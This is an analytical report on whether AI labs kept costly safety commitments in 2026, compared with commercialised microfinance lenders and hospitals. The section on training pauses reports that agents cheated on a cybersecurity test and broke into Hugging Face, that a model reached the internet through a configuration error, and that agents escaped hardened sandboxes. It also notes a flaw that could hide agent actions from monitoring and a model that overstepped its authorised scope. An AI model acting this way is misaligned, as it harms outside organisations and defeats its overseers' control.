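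On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

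The limits Michael described are broader than the two in the court record. He may have meant Anthropic's older terms, which it had offered to relax in a deal the two sides never signed. If those terms still apply, the company and the Pentagon disagree about more than the two restrictions debated in public.

The rest of the government has been less hostile. News reports in April said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion in September despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

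### What the refusal cost and gained

Anthropic gave the California court a forecast of multibillion-dollar losses, saying that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent. By September it said the designation had already cost it billions, according to Reuters. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul notes in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* that this is the company's own estimate, not an award of damages. The forecast assumed that all the measures would stay in force, but Lin suspended the broadest ones after 27 days, so Anthropic needs separate evidence for its claim about past losses.

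The documented losses are much smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

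| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract | Up to $200 million over two years | Contract ceiling, not money received |
| Lost revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars" | Anthropic's forecast with all measures in force |
| Annual revenue rate, 12 February | $14 billion | Anthropic's announcement |
| Annual revenue rate, May | More than $47 billion | Anthropic's announcement |
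| Claude's rank among free US iPhone apps, 28 February | First | Apple's download chart |

Anthropic's annual revenue rate, an estimate based on current sales, more than tripled in the three months after the refusal. A loss of $2 billion would have been about 4 per cent of the May rate. The exclusion did not cripple the company, but we can't tell how much faster it would have grown without the dispute.

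Anthropic also lost access to the military. In February Claude was the only model integrated into the military's classified systems, according to Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*. By May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight other companies. Labs often say they can influence military AI only by supplying it. If they are right, losing that access may matter more than losing the contract.

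Harris and Cho report that Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States the day after Trump's order, and that some users reportedly deleted ChatGPT to protest OpenAI's deal.

The export restrictions that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted from 12 to 30 June. They began three days after the company released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and Fable 5, a version with safeguards for general use, to the public. They covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The restrictions may have been unrelated to Anthropic's refusal in February, because a different department imposed them and the models' ability to find software flaws was a plausible reason on its own. They should count as a consequence of the refusal only if evidence emerges that officials connected the two.

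### Did the mission hold?

Just Security, writing before the deadline, saw the refusal as evidence that Anthropic's safety commitments were more than rhetoric. Later events support this view. Anthropic kept the restrictions after the government threatened to exclude it and after the government carried out the threat, even though it gave up access and put a large amount of revenue at risk. It told the Pentagon that giving up the restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The main uncertainty is the draft contract of early March. If Anthropic was about to accept wording that weakened the restrictions, this evidence is less convincing.

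Schneier and Sanders are more sceptical, arguing that Anthropic knew what it was getting into when it accepted a $200 million defence contract and a partnership with Palantir. Amodei said that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. During the talks, it also agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, which was a concession to the Pentagon, at least on paper. The refusal therefore shows that Anthropic would defend two limits within military work, but it can't show whether military work as a whole serves the company's mission, a question Anthropic had already decided when it took the contracts.

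Schneier and Sanders also think the refusal made commercial sense. The best models perform about equally well, they write, and users prefer the top one to the second or even the tenth best only about six times in ten. A reputation for trustworthiness can win customers in such a market, and they suggest it may have been worth more than the lost contracts. They call Amodei's stance "primarily posturing". The surge in downloads supports their commercial argument.

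But Anthropic had to decide before it knew how the public would react. Hegseth was threatening to cut it off from everyone who worked with the Pentagon, and the company could not know that a court would suspend the measures a month later. Still, the gain in reputation makes the refusal weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if keeping a promise brought only losses. A better test would be whether it keeps a promise at a loss when the public cannot see it do so.

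Anthropic kept two narrow promises. This looked like a large risk in February, but it had caused little visible damage by November. One of the promises, the ban on autonomous weapons, may lapse as the technology improves. If Anthropic later lifts that ban, it should be able to point to tests showing that its models have become reliable enough. Without such tests, the change would look like a delayed concession to the Pentagon.

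### The rivals who signed

xAI, the comparison lab, reportedly signed without restrictions in the last week of February. OpenAI and Google agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes but obtained some limits, most of them weaker than those Anthropic wanted. Neither had a published rule against such a contract at the time. Just Security therefore went too far in arguing that if Google, OpenAI or xAI took Anthropic's place, their safety commitments would turn out to be "marketing slogans". If OpenAI and Google drifted, the clearer evidence is their earlier decisions to loosen rules that would have conflicted with these contracts.

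In July OpenAI repeated that its Pentagon contracts rule out roughly the same two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Amodei had dismissed the safeguards OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was writing about a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's place.

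If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same terms from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for demanding. It may have accepted them because OpenAI's weapons clause largely follows the government's own rules, or because it needed to replace Anthropic quickly. Lin's finding suggests another explanation, that the Pentagon actually punished Anthropic for arguing in public. Comparing the last draft Michael sent to Anthropic with OpenAI's signed contract would help show which explanation is right.

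The Pentagon could also exclude Anthropic more easily because rivals were ready to sign, as Hegseth's remark about other suppliers suggests. Just Security had urged the labs to refuse together, since only a few companies can build the most capable models. Google signed two months later, after seeing what happened when Anthropic refused, so its signature is weaker evidence of what it would have accepted if it had been free to say no.

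## Have safety commitments held when keeping them was costly?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened written safety commitments that were becoming a burden. In 2026 both also paused training and held back models or features, mostly after their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The main exception is a six-week training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026, which it says was not caused by a safety problem. Most of these cases concern how fast and how carefully the labs build models, unlike Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which concerned what customers may do with them.

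### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to this problem over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team within days.

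Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting its promised share. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups.

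The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 units three years later, the pledge would still be worth 20 units, or 2 per cent of the new total. OpenAI could have kept the pledge while giving a shrinking share of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

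Fortune's sources were close to a team that had just lost its leaders, so they had reason to be disappointed. OpenAI could show whether it is keeping its commitment by publishing how much computing power alignment research has received across all its teams. It still has time to do so, because the four-year commitment ends in July 2027.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

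The clause is reasonable in one respect, since blocking a request in ChatGPT prevents less harm if criminals can already plan the same cyberattack with a rival's model. But it also lets the least careful developer set the level of safeguards for other labs. If one lab halves its safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own to slightly above that level and still keep its promise to be more protective, and any lab with a similar clause may follow.

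Anthropic had a similar exception in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. By mid-2025, neither lab was promising to keep its safeguards regardless of what its rivals did, though both had promised to say so publicly if they lowered them.

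### What Anthropic changed in its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and called each set of required safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). A model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon had to meet ASL-3, which required filters that are hard to trick and protection against theft of the model.

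Version 3.0 replaced this structure on 24 February 2026. The table compares the old policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or release of models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Company plans that don't depend on rivals, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
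| If safeguards aren't ready | Use equivalent interim measures or, failing that, withdraw or delete the model; pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Future safeguards | Further levels, mostly undefined | A strong argument that the risk is contained, without a fixed list of controls |
| Reporting | Summaries of safety reports when a model is released | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

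Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic's own protection is worse than theirs.

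Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation competition is most likely to produce. It has promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version as of July, keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is the labs' usual argument that if one developer pauses, careless rivals could take the lead and make the world less safe. Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high, which made it hard to persuade governments or other companies to act.

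Anthropic also wrote that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. It cited a finding by the research institute RAND that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic thought that defining the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them would defeat the purpose of the policy.

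Not all critics reject these reasons. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, told Time that he understood the change but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. The research institute GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. It also warns in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

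The argument that this was adaptation is incomplete. Anthropic had said in advance, in the footnote to version 2.2, how it would respond to careless rivals. But in version 3.0 it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

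Anthropic had already revised the policy in ways that made compliance easier. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that level's security had to withstand. It justified the exclusion by saying that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main route to the harms in question. That may be right, but the timing makes it look as though Anthropic lowered the standard to one it could meet.

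ASL-3 is also Anthropic's best example of its safety framework working. The company activated the ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that its models had passed the threshold, and the policy had pushed it to develop better filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version, which gives some support to the argument that one lab's example can influence others.

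Under version 3.0, Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for getting around its filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic judged the result itself, and meeting the goal did not require it to delay a model.

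The revision clearly weakens a promise, but it does not yet prove that Anthropic's conduct has drifted. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic had trained or released a model since February 2026 that version 2.2 would not have allowed.

### Pauses after agents escaped

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had held back until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.

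The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped all training and testing in which its most capable models used tools such as web browsers. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that this work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

OpenAI used the time to build training environments with no internet connection and then set teams of agents to break out of them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, which are meant to seal a program off from the rest of a computer, and found new routes to the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before training resumed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found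 further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

In July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem, in which Claude models had got out of misconfigured security tests and into the systems of three real organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, it said it had halted cyber evaluations run with outside parties and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

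No law forced either company to stop, but each had discovered that its models could attack outsiders, and continuing unchanged would have risked further break-ins and legal liability. Even a company with no safety mission would have had good reason to pause. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that California had sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth before safety.

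Still, OpenAI did more in September than it needed to do to contain the incident. A lab concerned only with speed would probably have stopped the affected run and kept the others going. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, but some of the work continued, and OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-6 Astra model between them, on 3 September. OpenAI therefore probably lost a few weeks of progress on future models, though neither company has given a figure for lost revenue.

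### Models and abilities held back

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported on 1 September that OpenAI had limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access over time.

OpenAI's safety framework worked roughly as intended here. The company gave up some sales to customers who wanted the unrestricted model, but it could still sell Astra for nearly everything else. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders in June, so OpenAI had less reason to fear that a rival would offer the same abilities to everyone. Before its release, the model already had a rating that called for strong safeguards, and the damage at Hugging Face had shown what could happen without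 them.

OpenAI gave up more with the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September it shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised. The tests caught the problem before any customer used the model, whereas both training pauses followed harm or an escape. The decision became public through a newspaper, so OpenAI seems to have expected little reputational gain from it, which makes it better evidence than an announced pause. But OpenAI was under close scrutiny two months after the Hugging Face attack, and another uncontrolled model could have harmed it far more than a late release.

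### Access for outside evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Outside testers had mostly examined finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development.

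Giving outside evaluators deep access exposes trade secrets and may produce embarrassing findings. Reuters reported in October that both labs had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic later became more open in the talks, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and on 15 October it announced terms with METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question what Anthropic removes.

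Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against evaluators having other significant business with the lab. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, but a large commercial partnership can create a similar conflict of interest.

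On 16 November, OpenAI announced Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

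These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Evaluators cannot access OpenAI's internal messaging system, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

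OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The terms Apollo published support his complaint, though he may hold a grievance against OpenAI. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

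In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026, whose blog is cited earlier as thezvi) thinks people should welcome the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but should also say that it breaks Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House Accord and doesn't mention the stronger pledge Altman made on 12 September. The accord, signed on 29 September, calls only for independent outside auditors or evaluators. Both labs made their promises after serious incidents and under political pressure, so neither programme was purely voluntary. Anthropic has largely kept its promise with METR, and OpenAI has partly kept its own.

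### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of early training for its next model from November to January, giving it an extra six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company is moving technical staff to safety and security work and building systems that better protect its models from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the delays costly and said no particular safety or security risk had caused them.

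If that account is right, this is the strongest case of restraint in 2026. No incident forced the delay, although the summer's break-ins had increased public pressure on all the labs. Anthropic went further than its policy required, since the policy calls for a delay only when the company has a clear lead or its rivals are safer. thezvi read the share filing from a month earlier to mean that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. A six-week delay is a modest change from that position, and a rival could overtake Anthropic in that time.

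It is uncertain how much Anthropic gave up by the delay. Six weeks of computing power from SpaceXAI costs about $4.3 billion at the rate due in December, but Anthropic can use the same machines to serve customers. During a wider fall in AI shares, its market value had dropped from about $1.5 trillion at the offer price to about $1.3 trillion by the time Amodei announced the delay, 11 days after trading began. Both values predate the announcement, so neither can be used to estimate what investors thought the delay would cost.

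In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. He adds that circumstances sometimes leave the company little choice, in ways outsiders can't easily see. The November delay could be such a case if Anthropic needed the time anyway to get its computers ready. METR may be able to use its access to check whether it did.

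### Advertising in ChatGPT

Some commercial decisions lead to accusations of drift even though they break no safety commitment. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for US adults on the free version or the cheapest subscription. Altman had said in 2024 that he thought of advertising as "a last resort". He was stating a preference, so the decision departs from what he led people to expect but doesn't break a promise.

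OpenAI argued in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts would serve its mission of benefiting everyone by helping to pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription. The company promised to label adverts, keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, and not sell users' conversations to advertisers. It also promised not to show adverts to people under 18 or next to sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

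Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned over the decision, wrote in the New York Times that the first adverts would probably follow these rules. She expected OpenAI to break them later, because advertising income would give it a strong incentive to do so. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and the company could use this information to influence them in ways that are hard to detect.

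Both arguments are plausible. Free access benefits the public, and hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without paying. But a business that sells adverts earns more when people spend more time with its product, whether or not that is good for them. Anthropic promised in the same month to keep Claude free of adverts, which costs it less than it would cost OpenAI because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. OpenAI's rules on advertising are specific enough for outsiders to check, so breaking them later would be better evidence of drift than introducing adverts was.

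### Why a simple count would mislead

| Case | Pressure or trigger | Outcome | Lab's explanation | Did it follow an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge, 2023 | Demand for chips elsewhere in the company | Team closed in 2024, reportedly far below its share | Other groups would take on the work | No |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Competitors with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own | Overall risk would not rise meaningfully | No |
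| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 | Competition, and safeguards too hard to build alone | Dropped; delay promised in two situations | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | No |
| OpenAI's August pause | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stronger controls needed | Yes |
| OpenAI's September pause | Model reached the internet | 11 days | Stronger containment needed | Yes |
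| GPT-6 Astra's cyber limits | "Critical" rating | Full abilities for a small group only | Risk of serious misuse | Partly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | October release shelved | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Partly |
| Anthropic's summer halt | Claude models entered three organisations' systems | Several weeks | Better alignment and security needed | Yes |
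| Anthropic's evaluators | Scrutiny, against fear of leaks | Promise largely kept with METR | Accountability without publishing secrets | Yes |
| OpenAI's evaluators | Scrutiny, against fear of leaks | Narrower access than promised | No standards yet; access will deepen | Yes |
| Anthropic's November delay | Competition and new shareholders | Six weeks, plus a pause in general releases | Precaution, with no specific risk | Not directly |
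| Adverts in ChatGPT, 2026 | Cost of free users | Testing began in February | Pays for wider access | No |

Counting only broken promises would favour labs that promise little. xAI, for example, could not have broken a pledge to devote a fifth of its computing power to alignment, because it never made one. The count would also miss Anthropic's change of policy, because Anthropic removed the promise before it applied. And it would leave out restraint that no written commitment required, such as the November delay.

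Counting pauses has the opposite fault, because a lab with more accidents has more reasons to pause. If one lab loses control of its agents four times in a year and stops for a week each time, while another keeps its agents contained and never stops, the count favours the first lab even though the second has been more careful. Several pauses in the table are responses to failures of this kind. The length of a pause isn't a good measure either, since a short halt to all training can set a lab back more than a long halt to one unimportant project.

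Both counts also depend on what becomes public. Labs announce restraint that makes them look responsible, while reporters and former employees are more likely to reveal a broken promise. None of the 12 cases involves Google DeepMind, which may have faced fewer conflicts between safety and speed or resolved them privately.

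## Did other mission-driven organisations drift when they turned commercial?

Some probably did. Non-profit lenders to the poor made larger loans, on average, after they became for-profit companies, which suggests that some moved to richer customers. American hospitals that made the same change earned more money without measurably harming their patients. Most of the listed companies with a legal public benefit purpose listed their shares in 2020 or later, so their record is short. Together these cases offer a longer record than the AI labs do, but not a reliable estimate of how often mission-driven organisations drift after they turn commercial.

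### The accusation against microfinance

Microfinance provides very small loans and other services to people whom banks usually refuse. It began in the 1970s as charitable work funded by donors. In 1992 a Bolivian non-profit lender, PRODEM, became a shareholder-owned bank, BancoSol. More than 200 lenders have since become banks, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. One of the best known is Compartamos in Mexico, whose public share sale made a handful of people about $450 million.

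Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in microfinance, argued that better-off clients crowd out poorer ones in any credit scheme. A loan of $1,000 takes little more staff time than a loan of $100 and earns far more interest, so a profit-seeking lender has a reason to prefer the larger one. Defenders of commercial lenders reply that seeking profit makes lenders cut costs and look for new customers, including poorer ones. They add that non-profit lenders in most countries may not accept voluntary savings, as the network Women's World Banking points out, and so can't lend those savings to other clients. AI labs make a similar case when they say that commercial success pays for their mission.

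### What Mersland and Strøm found

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, tested the accusation on 379 lenders in 74 countries. Their data came from rating agencies and covered 1998 to 2008, usually with four years for each lender. They mainly measured the average loan, assuming that poor people borrow small sums, and had 1,159 observations of it. They also recorded whether each lender mainly lent to groups or individuals, worked mainly in rural areas, and deliberately favoured women. Group lending matters because members vouch for each other, which lets people without collateral borrow.

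The average loan, adjusted for local prices, was 2.2 per cent smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average income per person in developing countries nearly doubled between 1998 and 2008. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Group lending and rural lending became slightly more common. But the share of lenders that deliberately favoured women fell by 35 per cent between 2001 and 2007. Mersland and Strøm concluded that the measures together did not show drift, although this last one pointed towards it.

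To explain what makes a lender change its loan size, they started from a standard equation for a bank's profit. With slightly simplified symbols it is

P = (i − r)L + (r(1 − a) − d)D − C − R

where P is profit after an allowance for risk, L is total lending, i is the interest rate borrowers pay, and r is the rate at which banks lend to each other. D is total deposits, d is the rate paid to savers, a is the share of deposits that the lender must keep in reserve, and C is running costs. R is the allowance for risk, which grows with the uncertainty of profits and with the lender's dislike of uncertainty. In words, a lender earns a margin on its loans and another on its deposits, then subtracts its costs and something for risk.

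Dividing by the number of borrowers, N, and solving for the average loan gives

L/N = [P/N + C/N + R/N − (r(1 − a) − d)D/N] ÷ (i − r)

According to the equation, average loans are larger when a lender makes more profit from each borrower or when each borrower costs more to serve. Suppose an invented lender has no deposits, no allowance for risk and a margin of 20 per cent. If each borrower costs $40 a year to serve and brings in $10 of profit, the average loan must be $250, because 20 per cent of $250 is $50. To earn $20 of profit from each borrower, the lender must raise the average loan to $300. But if it also cuts the cost per borrower to $30, it can earn that $20 with an average loan of $250.

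The data broadly fitted the prediction. In the main estimate, the average loan was about $3 larger for each extra dollar of profit per borrower and about $3.90 larger for each extra dollar of cost. The result for cost was statistically significant in all three versions of the analysis, but the result for profit was significant only at the 10 per cent level in the main version and disappeared in another. Lenders with higher costs were also more likely to lend to individuals, work in towns and pay less attention to women. Mersland and Strøm inferred that inefficient lenders are the most likely to drift, and that falling costs had probably offset the effect of profit across the industry.

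Their study has three weaknesses as evidence about commercialisation. Mersland and Strøm acknowledge that lenders making smaller loans may have entered the sample later, which could hide growth in loan size at the others. They also treated each lender's method and main market as fixed, so the apparent shifts towards groups and villages can only reflect a changing mix of lenders. Finally, loan size doesn't show whether a lender has begun to exploit the same poor customers. The invented lender could earn its extra $10 on a $250 loan by raising its margin from 20 to 24 per cent. This is why interest rates were part of the controversy over Compartamos.

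### Lenders that changed their legal form

Few lenders became companies, so an average across the whole industry is weak evidence about those that did. Mersland and Strøm called for research on that group, and later studies of it found more signs of drift.

*Institutional transformation and mission drift in microfinance* (Wagenaar, 2012) used data on 1,558 lenders from 1996 to 2010. Of the 631 that were non-profit non-governmental organisations, 43 became for-profit and another 16 changed their legal form but stayed non-profit. At the lenders that became for-profit, loans grew relative to national income per person, compared both with other non-profits and with their own earlier lending. The study found no such effect at the 16 that stayed non-profit. This suggests that the profit motive mattered more than the upheaval of restructuring, although 16 lenders are too few to be sure. The lenders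 that became for-profit also had a share of women borrowers about 4 percentage points lower than comparable non-profits.

*From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) followed 66 non-profit lenders that became shareholder-owned firms between the early 1990s and 2011. The average loan rose from $566 before the change to $1,368 after it, growing fastest in the year of the change and the year after. The study used each lender's earlier record to predict what would have happened without the change. It estimated that interest income as a share of lending fell by 3.9 percentage points more than it otherwise would have, so borrowers probably paid lower rates. Lower rates don't fit easily with the idea that the lenders simply became greedier, but they would also be expected if the lenders had moved to larger and safer customers.

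The study had no control group of lenders that stayed non-profit. D'Espallier and colleagues doubted that such a group would be comparable, since lenders that choose to convert may already differ from those that don't. Two earlier studies they review did use matched groups, one with 25 converted lenders and the other with 68, and both found larger loans after conversion. *Mission Drift in Microfinance*, a study of 600 lenders, also found signs of drift among rapidly commercialising lenders, but it used data from 2007 alone and so could not follow any lender over time. The results from Wagenaar and from D'Espallier and colleagues aren't independent, because both used the same industry database and probably included many of the same lenders.

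### Does a larger loan mean a richer borrower?

A lender's average loan can also rise for reasons that fit its mission. Kar (2013), in *Double Bottom-lines in Microfinance*, describes two. In progressive lending, a client who repays a small first loan may borrow more the next time. In cross-subsidy, a lender takes on wealthier clients and uses the profit from them to cover its losses on poor ones. If a lender with 1,000 borrowers owing $200 each adds 500 who owe $1,000 each, its average loan rises from $200 to $467, even if it keeps all its poor clients.

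Serrano-Cinca, Fuertes-Callén and Cuéllar-Fernández (2022), in *The Relationship Between Microfinance Mission Drift and Financial Returns to Stakeholders*, conclude that some lenders have abandoned their mission, but doubt that the whole industry has. They add that some clients ask for larger loans because they are no longer poor, and in those cases the lender has succeeded.

Roy Mersland, who worked on both the 2010 study and the study of 66 conversions, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the larger loans could mean a move upmarket or simply better funding for the same customers. He also said that conversion can shut out poor people unintentionally, because banks have to ask for more paperwork and clients who can't produce a tax card or a marriage certificate often lose access. A lender's managers might see this kind of drift as just obeying the law.

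Better measures would help distinguish between these explanations. Mersland and Strøm suggested measuring the average loan to new customers, which leaves out clients who have prospered with the lender, and the share of clients below a fixed poverty line. If loans to new customers grew much faster than local incomes while the number of poor clients fell, progressive lending and cross-subsidy could not explain the pattern.

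### Non-profit hospitals that became for-profit

Hospitals offer a larger group of conversions and a more direct measure of harm. In a 2014 study in the medical journal JAMA, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 US hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that had not converted. They looked at the two years before and the two years after each conversion, leaving out the conversion year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*.

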